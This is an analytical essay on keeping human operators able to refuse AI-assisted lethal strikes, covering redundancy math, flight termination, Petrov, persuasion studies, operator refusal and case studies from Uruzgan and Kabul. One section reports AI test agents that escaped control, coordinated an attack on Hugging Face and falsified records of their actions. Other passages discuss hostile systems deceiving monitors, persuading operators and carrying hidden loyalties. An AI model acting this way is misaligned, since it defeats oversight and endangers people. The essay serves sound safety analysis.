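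Unrelated faults are also more dangerous if an adversary can observe them and choose when to act. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time are both down 1 time in 10,000. If their condition changes at random every minute, a system that monitors them would wait an average of 10,000 minutes, or about a week, for both to be down. With a *β* of 0.1, the average wait is about 15 hours.

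Separation still makes an attack harder. If a hostile system has to take over two servers and has a 20% chance with each, it succeeds with both only 4% of the time, provided that success with one doesn't make the other easier. That assumption is probably too optimistic, since an AI system that is good at breaking into computers can use the same skill on both. A simple radio switch with no networked software would give it much less to attack.

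### Agents outside their limits in 2026

AI systems have already breached limits that people relied on. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

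OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 joined the attack, which was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

The agents weren't operating weapons. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how an automated test would score them, and nothing in this account suggests that they wanted political or military power. But it would have been a mistake to treat one agent's report as an independent check on another's, or to trust every log. An operator would be in a similar position if strike software kept the only record of its own recommendations.

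The investigators themselves depended on OpenAI, working at its premises for six days and using data it supplied. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say no removal was important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. People investigating a suspicious strike would need similar access.

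### Flight termination systems

Missile and rocket ranges have long had to stop machines whose own computers may be faulty. In the United States, they use a flight termination system to do this.

1. Before launch, safety staff set limits on where the vehicle may fly, allowing for errors in tracking.
2. During the flight, tracking equipment sends the vehicle's position to a safety official in real time. If the vehicle's own guidance system is one of the sources, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a tracking source independent of any system that aids the guidance to validate its data before anyone uses them in a decision to terminate.
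3. If the vehicle crosses a limit, the official operates a switch. A ground transmitter sends the command, and a backup takes over automatically if it fails.
4. Equipment on the vehicle receives the command and ends the flight, usually by stopping the engines or breaking the vehicle up with explosives. This equipment must work independently of the vehicle's other systems, so a failed guidance computer can't disable it.

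The arrangement gives the official an independent source of information and an independent abort channel. US rules also require protection against radio interference that might block a termination command or trigger one by accident. They allow some sharing. For example, a passive part such as an antenna doesn't always need a duplicate.

The US aviation regulator now distinguishes between highly reliable and reduced-reliability systems. Its guidance for reduced-reliability systems (Federal Register, 2025) says that no credible fault should raise the risk to the public above that of normal operation. It also recommends tests like those in a standard from the Range Commanders Council, a body of US test ranges.

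A range official has an easier job than an operator in a war. The official only has to know where the vehicle is, not who is inside a building, and the area below is usually clear of people, so a mistaken termination usually destroys only the rocket. Missiles in combat normally fly without a termination system, partly because an enemy could try to trigger it. That risk is a good reason to protect the link, but it doesn't show that a separate link is impossible. Some newer rockets use an onboard computer, independent of the guidance system, to decide whether to terminate the flight, but this gives nobody on the ground a chance to refuse.

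### Two-person control

The American two-person rule for nuclear forces is a different precedent, intended mainly to stop one person from acting alone. It requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other.

A launch order reaches a control centre for land-based Minuteman missiles as a coded message. Two officers decode it and compare it with authentication codes from a safe with a separate lock for each officer. If both find the order valid, they turn their launch switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control centre normally has to do the same, so a launch takes four people.

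Requiring four officers to take part in a launch protects well against a rogue or confused officer, but much less against a wrongful order. All four depend on the same message and codes, so a forger who had both could deceive all of them. The officers also can't tell from the codes whether the president, who can order a launch alone, has accurate information. And a crew that refuses may not prevent the launch, because any two of a squadron's five control centres can carry out the order. The designers included this redundancy so that the force could survive an attack that destroyed some of the centres.

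A second operator at the same screen might stop a colleague from firing on impulse, but would see the same false information.

### Petrov and the missing confirmation

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

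Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and nothing else had confirmed the launches. He also admitted he had been far from certain. It is hard to know how close the alarm came to starting a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for more evidence whatever he told them.

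A missing confirmation is a reason for doubt only if the second source would have detected a real attack by then. Suppose a radar detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. It is silent 5% of the time when there is an attack and 99% of the time when there isn't, so silence is about 20 times as likely if there is no attack. But a radar that can't yet detect missiles below the horizon is silent whether or not there is an attack. Soviet ground radars could detect the missiles only some minutes into their flight, so the radars' silence was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed.

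An operator therefore needs to know both what a second source shows and when it should have responded. That source also has to be separate from the first. If the satellite's software had supplied the radar display, the false missiles could have appeared there too, and Petrov would have lost one of his reasons for doubt. His background may also have helped. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education.

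### Persuasion as a threat to independent judgement

An operator with separate sensors and a separate abort switch could still be talked out of using them. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader.

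Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The advantage seems to have come from the volume of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell them apart.

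The results may not apply to strikes. Participants discussed policy with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than many target reviews, and had no sensor data to consult. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that matters little here because an operator only has to stay persuaded until the last abort point. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test for this.

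It is also unclear how much more persuasive a system would be if it tailored its messages to the individual operator. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

A sensible precaution is to prevent the targeting system from arguing with the operator at all. It could fill in a few short fields, such as the target's location and the date of the latest image, while a separate source answered questions. Slowing down a chatbot would be less effective, since an AI restricted in this way was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The ban on arguing should also cover commanders and second reviewers, or the system could persuade the people the operator calls for confirmation.

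### AI monitors and several suppliers

No person can read everything that a large targeting system produces, so a second AI system could monitor it. A monitor could compare every target with recent images and hold any strike where the sources disagree. Suppose the operator and the monitor each miss 10% of wrongful strikes. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If half of each one's errors come from a common cause, the beta-factor formula gives

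0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)² = 5.25%.

The monitor still cuts the operator's misses by nearly half. If the targeting system is hostile, though, a monitor built from the same model may share its aims, and false entries can mislead a monitor that reads only the targeting system's logs. The monitor should have its own data and be able to hold a strike but not start one. A hostile monitor could then obstruct legitimate attacks, so a named commander would need the power to overrule it, as with an operator's objection.

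Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that the monitor and the targeting system share a hidden fault. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers and that no single person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. It also argues that an AI system that helps build its successors could pass a hidden loyalty on to them. Products with different names might therefore carry the same loyalty. Suppliers can also share a base model, a cloud provider or a maintenance contractor.

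The benefit of using two suppliers depends on how the military uses their systems. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of delivering a compromised system. If both systems must agree before a strike, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%. If each system controls half the force, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk with a single supplier. One compromised system would control only half the force, but that could still be enough for a coup.

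Requiring the systems to agree delays strikes, and when they disagree somebody has to find out why. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance mistakes. Using different suppliers also can't correct an error in data that both systems use, such as the outdated record for Minab.

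## Variety among operators

An operator with good information, enough time and a working abort control can refuse a strike and still save no one, because another operator may carry it out. Whether a refusal stops the strike depends on what the other operators do and on how alike they are. Operators have variety to the extent that they differ in what they know, how they learned the job and what they are prepared to do, so that they respond differently to a wrongful order.

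### Twenty operators and one order

Suppose that 20 operators receive the same wrongful order, and each refuses it with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, so that one person's choice reveals nothing about another's, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Even if each operator nearly always complies, a group of them will probably include someone who objects. But operators seldom decide independently, because a convincing but false picture of the situation makes all of them less likely to refuse, and an obviously criminal order makes all of them more likely to.

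The beta-binomial model, which has nothing to do with the beta-factor model of equipment failures, represents this in two steps. Each order first gets its own refusal probability from a beta distribution, a flexible curve covering the range from 0 to 1. Every operator then refuses that order with that probability. The curve has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which follow from the average refusal probability *p* and the correlation *ρ* between any two operators' decisions:

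*a* = *p*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*.

A correlation of 0 means that operators decide independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always decide alike. With *p* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.3, *a* is about 0.117 and *b* about 2.217. The chance that none of the 20 refuses is

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + 19)/(*a* + *b* + 19) ≈ 0.75,

so the chance that at least one refuses falls from 0.64 to about 0.25. The average number of refusals is one per order in both cases. With the correlation, though, three-quarters of wrongful orders meet no refusal at all, and the rest meet about four each.

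The strike may go ahead even when somebody refuses. Suppose it needs only 10 of the 20 operators, and each refuses independently with probability 0.3, six times as often as before. The strike fails only if at least 11 refuse. On average six do, and the chance of 11 or more is 1.7%, so the strike goes ahead about 98% of the time.

Correlation has the opposite effect in this case, as the chances of stopping the strike show when each operator refuses with probability 0.3:

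| Refusals needed to stop the strike | Independent operators | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 11 of 20 | 1.7% | 22% |

When one refusal is enough to stop a strike, disagreement among operators helps because it makes it more likely that at least one will refuse. If stopping the strike takes 11 refusals, scattered dissenters almost never reach that number, and the strike stops only when something leads many operators to refuse together. Variety therefore stops a campaign of strikes only where refusers are hard to replace, or where a single refusal is binding or visible to others.

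### Replacing the people who refuse

If 20 operators carry out 100 strikes a day and one walks out, the other 19 have to do about 5.3 each instead of 5. If only three people know how to run a particular weapon, losing one removes a third of the force's capacity to use it.

Software makes it easier to replace operators who refuse because it reduces the number of people a force needs. In an extreme case, a 20-person team used Maven to do targeting work that had once required 2,000 people. If the force still had 2,000 qualified people, 99% of them could refuse and the work would continue, as long as somebody could find the 20 who would comply. An AI trying to take control, with access to personnel files and old messages, could probably find them faster than a human plotter could. Assigning operators by lot, using equipment that the targeting system can't reach, would make it harder to pick willing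 ones.

A binding refusal blocks the target until somebody rechecks it, so looking for a replacement operator is pointless. But it can also delay rightful strikes. Suppose the 20 operators cannot tell wrongful strikes from rightful ones, and each independently refuses 5% of each kind. If each had a veto, together they would hold up 64% of the rightful strikes as well as 64% of the wrongful ones.

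### Refusal as a social act

These calculations treat each operator's disposition as fixed, but people also respond to what their colleagues do. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who told participants at Yale University in the early 1960s to give a "learner" electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. When participants were alone with the experimenter, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

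For *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram sat each participant beside two actors posing as volunteers. One actor quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on. Of 40 participants, 36 defied him before the end, compared with 14 of 40 in the original version. When both actors kept going instead, 11 of 40 defied him. The actors' compliance may have made little difference because most participants in the original version had already complied.

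Jerry Burger did not find the same effect in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He ended each session around 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of the 40 people who saw nobody refuse, 28 (70%) were willing to go further, compared with 19 of the 30 (63%) who first saw one peer refuse at 90 volts. That difference could easily be chance. Burger used one refuser instead of two, and the refuser stopped before the learner demanded to be let out, so participants may have put the refusal down to squeamishness. If these differences explain the result, an operator's refusal will influence others more when they can see the reason for it and when a second person agrees.

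Milgram's percentages should be read with some caution. His participants in these versions were all men. Gina Perry and colleagues also reported in 2020 that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so some of the apparent obedience was probably disbelief.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids that problem by using real, mildly painful shocks. Hardly anyone disobeyed in her earlier experiments, so she designed a new procedure for *A Novel Experimental Approach to Study Disobedience to Authority* (2021). One volunteer receives orders to shock another, earns about five euro cents per shock, and can refuse each time. The experiment counts refusals over many orders instead of recording a single breaking point, and the counts differ a good deal from person to person. This suggests that some of the variety a force needs already exists among ordinary people. But the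 volunteers risked only a few cents by refusing and decided without peers, so the experiment can't show how refusal would spread through a military unit.

Making refusals visible has a drawback, because operators who know what their colleagues decided no longer decide independently. One solution is to have each operator record a decision before seeing anyone else's, and then show all of them any objection and the reason for it. The targeting system must not control what they are shown, because a hostile system could hide refusals or falsely report to each operator that the other 19 have approved.

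### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

A commander who can't find enough willing operators may be able to use machines instead. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, compares what happens when people and machines receive dishonest instructions. It reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in six were honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, an officer who tells a targeting system to maximise damage might never give an order that anyone would recognise as unlawful.

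In other experiments, people and language models received instructions that participants had written in ordinary language. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied roughly 25–40% of the time and the models roughly 60–95%, depending on the task and the model. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about ethics did.

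The experiments involved small sums of money, and nobody was in danger. The people carrying out the instructions were strangers to whoever wrote them, so soldiers facing a superior might well refuse less often. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Twenty copies of one model tend to give the same answer to the same order, so they add very little variety. If the model refuses 5% of wrongful orders and its copies always agree, the chance that at least one of the 20 refuses is still 5%. It would be 64% for 20 people who decided independently and each had a 5% chance of refusing.

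### Two military refusals

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, received an oral order to take his troops into Beijing and enforce martial law against the protests in Tiananmen Square. He refused to lead the troops. In a recording of his court martial that appeared online in November 2025, he says he had argued that the country's political institutions should discuss the matter first. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

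Xu's refusal didn't keep his troops out of Beijing. He commanded thousands of soldiers, but his deputies could command them too, and the army put another officer in charge. The 38th Group Army was among the units that fired on civilians on the night of 3–4 June. The leadership also brought in troops from several military regions, so no single commander could have stopped the operation. The public learned little about what Xu had done until much later.

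A refusal in Moscow two years later was more effective. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. They relied on Alpha, an elite counter-terrorism unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Alpha's officers refused, other commanders held back their troops, and the assault did not take place. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

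Few units could have replaced Alpha in an assault on a defended building, and commanders who knew that others were wavering had less reason to go first. The crowds around the building and the plotters' hesitation also mattered. Much of the evidence should be treated with some caution because it comes from officers who had good reason to say afterwards that they had refused. Still, the two cases fit the arithmetic fairly well, because a single refuser in Beijing was easy to replace, while in Moscow several refused at about the same time and one of them had rare skills.

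### What makes operators alike

Armed forces make their members more alike in several ways, usually for good reasons, and the first is selection. Drone units attract people who are comfortable with drones, and commanders prefer operators who complete their tasks. Penalties for refusing also push out the people most likely to refuse, so a force can lose variety among its operators without anyone intending it.

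Shared training has a similar effect. The US Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians in October 2026, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). Candidates take a 19-week course in which they build drones that can navigate to their targets without GPS or radio signals, relying mainly on AI. They then advise commanders at brigade and group level. These specialists may well spot faults that a busy commander would miss. But if the course taught a mistaken rule about when to trust the navigation software, its graduates would take it to every brigade they joined.

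Suppose two operators each miss 20% of wrongful strikes, and their errors are independent. Then 4% of wrongful strikes get past both operators. A shared course cuts each operator's misses to 10%, but half of the remaining misses come from something the course taught them both. By the formula for common-cause failure, 5.25% of wrongful strikes now get past both, slightly more than before the course, even though each operator misses half as many.

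Military life may also change how people relate to orders. In *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020), Caspar and colleagues compared civilians with Belgian cadets and soldiers. Participants could give another person painful shocks, either by choice or on orders. The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what one's actions bring about, by asking people to estimate the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone. The delay usually seems shorter when an action feels like one's own. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken the sense of agency even when people chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one. The study compared different people instead of following the same ones through training, so selection could explain part of the result. If training is responsible, officers' training may contain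 something that would help drone operators.

A single command can give every operator the same instructions and judge them by the same standard, which is useful when the instructions are right. But when a standing order sets too low a threshold for classifying a building as military, operators under separate commands are more likely to avoid the error.

A shared decision aid probably matters most, because it can give otherwise different people the same false belief at the same time. Suppose an aid makes nine out of ten wrongful strikes look so justified that nobody refuses them, and raises enough doubt about the tenth that each operator refuses it with probability 0.5. Each operator still refuses 5% of wrongful strikes overall. But the chance that at least one of the 20 refuses a given wrongful strike is only about 10%, and hiring more operators won't raise it.

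In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem with a mathematical model of firms that rank job applicants. They showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Unlike employers, who compete for applicants, targeting teams don't compete for targets, so the result applies to them only loosely. But it shows why testing an aid with one operator at a time can miss a harm that appears only when everyone uses it.

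### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, and the Pentagon would introduce new occupational specialties in each military department (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth discussed the plan with the service secretaries on 14 October. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

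According to Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, the founding memorandum gives the proposed command its own manpower, budget and purchasing authority, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel. It would support the existing regional commands, such as Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran. Those commands would presumably still order the strikes, so the plan doesn't clearly put every drone operator under one commander.

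Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, thinks it would be a very bad idea for the new command to run drone operations for all the services. According to the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, he argues that those operations need to stay closely integrated with the forces they support. His concern is military effectiveness, but keeping operators in different services would also preserve some variety among them.

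The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it under existing law, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and some of its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. A Senate defence bill provides for a similar command with its own career fields. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the bill as permitting such a command, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to set one up.

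Changes to careers may come sooner than the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields, while the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has.

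The plan could reduce variety mainly through what operators learn and use. Hegseth said the command would be the department's main buyer of autonomous technology, The Daily Beast reports. The Army has separately ordered an expansion of its robotics careers and put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems, according to National Law Review. Central purchasing makes it easier to fix a known fault everywhere, but also to give every unit the same targeting aid.

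Other parts of the plan could increase variety. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes an intention to move purchasing decisions and money closer to frontline units, which might then choose different equipment. But two units can buy different drones and still run the same targeting software, so the variety that matters for refusal is in the software and the data. The Pentagon could protect that variety fairly cheaply by using more than one school, exchanging instructors between services and keeping at least two targeting aids with separate sources of data.

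### Uneven law and bad reasons

Lawyers and commanders have good reasons to dislike variety among operators. The law of armed conflict applies to everyone equally, so whether a family's house is struck shouldn't depend on who is on shift. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that judges, doctors and insurance underwriters often judge the same case very differently, and they treat most of this variation as error.

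Operators can also refuse out of prejudice, fear or loyalty to a party. In March 1914, Brigadier General Hubert Gough and 57 officers of his cavalry brigade, at the Curragh camp in Ireland, said they would rather accept dismissal than march against Ulster unionists, who opposed the British government's plan for Irish self-government. The war minister gave Gough a written assurance that the army would not have to impose the plan on Ulster. The government soon disowned it, but ministers could no longer count on their troops. The officers refused openly, together, and in numbers that would have been hard to replace, which makes refusal just as effective for a bad cause as for a good one.

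Operators can follow one legal standard while having different evidence and experience. Kahneman and colleagues recommend collecting several independent judgements before people discuss a case. If two reviewers disagree about striking a house, a third can look at new evidence and read their written reasons. The result should then depend less on who is on shift than it would with a single reviewer.

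A mistaken refusal also does much less harm when it delays an attack on a fixed building than when it lets a missile through to a city. Armed forces can therefore make refusals binding for most attacks on fixed targets, and let another operator take over at once in urgent defence.

This doesn't fully answer the worry raised by the Curragh officers, who refused to enforce a policy rather than to carry out a particular strike. An army whose members can block a coup can also block an elected government. Limiting the right of refusal to particular strikes, and requiring a reason someone else can check, reduces that danger but can't remove it.

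## Teleoperation against the five conditions

Teleoperation leaves more to the operator than supervised autonomy or autonomous terminal engagement does. The operator watches live video, and the strike usually fails if they stop working to complete it.

### How an MQ-9 crew carries out a strike

An MQ-9 has a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator who runs the camera and the laser. They may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. When an MQ-9 crashed in Central Command's region in August 2025 after a 19-hour mission, its crew at the time belonged to a squadron in South Dakota, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*.

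Most strikes by the Air Force wing that flies these drones are on targets that come up during a mission. Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, an official Air Force article, describes the usual steps:

1. The crew finds a possible target and tells the controller working with the troops on the ground.
2. The ground commander checks the target with a lawyer and with a specialist who estimates civilian harm, then seeks approval from the first one-star general in the chain of command.
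3. The controller gives the crew a standard attack briefing and clearance to fire.
4. The pilot squeezes the trigger and releases a Hellfire missile.
5. The sensor operator holds a laser on the target to guide the missile in.

The process takes anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. The pilot, sensor operator, controller, commander and general can each stop it.

Distance delays both what the crew sees and what it does. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels at least 71,600 km up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The video makes that trip to reach the crew, and the crew's response makes it again, so the minimum delay is about half a second. Compressing, encrypting and routing the signals adds more, and common estimates of the total delay are between one and two seconds.

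### Steering a missile away

A laser-guided missile flies towards laser light reflected from the target. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Arms MQ-9 Reaper Drone with APKWS Rockets* describes a smaller MQ-9 rocket that also detects the reflected light and corrects its path after launch. A sensor operator can therefore move the point of impact by moving the laser spot. Switching the laser off is riskier, because a missile without laser light to follow may still land near the original target.

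How late the operator can do this depends on the link, the laser and the missile. Suppose the link takes 1.5 seconds and the operator needs 3 seconds to move the spot smoothly enough for the missile to follow. If the missile can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, moving its impact by 100 metres takes

√(2 × 100 / 20) ≈ 3.2 seconds.

The total is 7.7 seconds, so the last abort point is about 8 seconds before impact. These values are illustrative, not published figures for the Hellfire. With a 30-second flight, as in Kabul, the crew would have about 22 seconds to change its mind.

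The operator also needs somewhere harmless to send the missile. That is easy to find on an empty mountain road, but in a crowded neighbourhood, a missile diverted by 100 metres may hit another family's house.

### Flying a first-person-view drone

A first-person-view (FPV) attack drone is a small aircraft with an explosive charge and a camera in its nose. The pilot watches the video through goggles or on a screen and flies the drone into the target. Units vary, but typically a commander watching video from a second, higher drone assigns the target and a crew of two or three carries out the strike, seldom with a lawyer or a general involved.

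Many FPV drones use radio, and the picture often breaks up as the drone descends behind trees or buildings. Jamming can cut it off sooner. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Light crosses 20 km of fibre in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so almost all the video delay comes from the camera and screen.

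An FPV pilot can turn the drone aside very late. Suppose the drone is flying at 25 metres per second, the pilot takes 0.5 seconds to react, the video and controls add 0.1 seconds, and the drone needs 1.4 seconds to move 10 metres sideways. The last abort point is then 2 seconds before impact, when the drone is 50 metres away. If a radio-controlled drone loses its picture before that point, the pilot can no longer make an informed decision to abort.

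| | MQ-9 with a Hellfire | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the target | The crew and distant analysts, sometimes the ground commander | The pilot, and often a commander with a second drone |
| Link delay, image and response | About 1–2 seconds | Usually well under a second |
| Who has to agree | Pilot, sensor operator, controller, ground commander, usually a general | Pilot and a local commander |
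| Release to impact | About 30 seconds in Kabul | No separate release; the flight lasts minutes |
| Last abort point (illustrative) | 8 seconds before impact | 2 seconds before impact, with a clear picture |

### Which conditions hold

Both systems only partly meet the condition of accurate information. An MQ-9 crew can watch people for hours, but from a great height and through a narrow field of view. An FPV pilot gets a much closer view, but only at the end of the flight, and usually relies on someone else to identify the target.

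An MQ-9 crew can keep circling before release, so it generally has enough time to refuse then, and much less afterwards. An FPV pilot may fly for several minutes but can use only a short part of that time to judge the target. A pilot who can first tell a child from a soldier at 200 metres is 8 seconds from impact, and the last 2 seconds are too late to abort.

Teleoperation is strongest on authority and a working means to abort. The MQ-9 pilot can decline to fire, the sensor operator can move the laser, and the FPV pilot can steer away. But a commander may still be able to send another drone.

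Teleoperation is weaker on independence. An MQ-9 crew's video and commands pass through much of the same equipment and software, so a single fault can affect both. A fibre-optic drone has a shorter path with fewer points open to interference, but its pilot has no separate view unless a second drone provides one.

An MQ-9 strike may have many observers in different places, but variety is limited because they often watch the same video. FPV pilots work in many units with different equipment and experience, which adds variety across a whole force. But any one attack still depends mainly on a single pilot, and another pilot may be available nearby.

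### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with Afghan troops near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A few miles away, three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. A crew in Nevada did most of the surveillance, flying a Predator, the MQ-9's smaller predecessor.

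Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the morning from the Army's investigation file. At 5:36, analysts in Florida watching the Predator's video reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later reported two. The crew didn't believe them, and the pilot told the controller in Khod that there were two "possible" children. The analysts later revised their assessment to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

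When the vehicles turned west, away from Khod, the crew suspected they were circling to attack. The lead analyst wrote that they were too far from the US forces for that, but nobody passed her assessment to the controller. The pilot later said he had made the calls he thought safest for the troops on the ground. In signal detection terms, he had set his threshold to avoid missing an attack, which made a wrongful strike more likely.

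Some time after 8:20, a military lawyer at the headquarters in Kandahar advised that the grounds for a strike were insufficient. Officers there decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander, who had authority to order a strike against an imminent threat, didn't know about this plan. To reach him, headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew. The crew would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on a satellite phone.

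The commander said he told headquarters between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to clear the helicopters to attack. An officer in Kandahar said they would have stopped him if he had told them. Investigators couldn't confirm either account because the transcripts they had of his reports ended at 6:50.

The strike, at 8:46, came from the helicopters rather than the Predator. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) puts the vehicles 21 km from Khod by then, although other accounts put them 11 to 15 km away. Village elders counted 23 dead, while US investigators identified 15 or 16. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present.

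| Who could have stopped it | How and when | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | By passing on the analysts' doubts, from 5:36 onwards | They discounted or withheld them |
| Headquarters in Kandahar | By contacting the commander, after the lawyer's advice | They say they didn't know a strike was coming |
| Ground commander | By withholding clearance, until the attack | He had neither the lawyer's advice nor the analysts' full assessment |
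| Helicopter crews | By not firing | They couldn't see the Predator's video and believed troops were already in combat |

The helicopter crews' belief came from a change in wording. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached them as a call for help from troops under attack.

The information that should have stopped the strike was in Florida, while the commander with authority to stop it was in Khod. An official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), acknowledges that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going. It also credits him with patience, but the investigation found that the time he gained "was wasted" because the crew's reports were inaccurate and the command posts' analysis was poor.

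Holder's further explanation is that the crew spent the time looking for what the rules required before a strike, such as weapons, adult men and hostile movements, and never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents. He warns that a single case can't show how common this is. If his explanation is right, more hours of watching could have made the strike more likely, because the crew could have added almost any movement to the case for it.

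### Kabul, August 2021

The Kabul strike also followed hours of surveillance. According to U.S. Central Command's timeline (2021), the white Toyota arrived at a compound linked to the local branch of Islamic State at 8:52 a.m. Its occupants collected a bag, and people later loaded the car with items that the watchers took to be explosives. Over 36 hours, the military had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and some mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The Air Force's inspector general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even a computer bag seemed suspicious, because the bomber who attacked the airport three days earlier had used one.

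The car backed into a courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. The team had eight hours to study the car but only about two minutes to study the courtyard. Allowing for the missile's flight, they had perhaps a minute and a half to look for civilians before launch.

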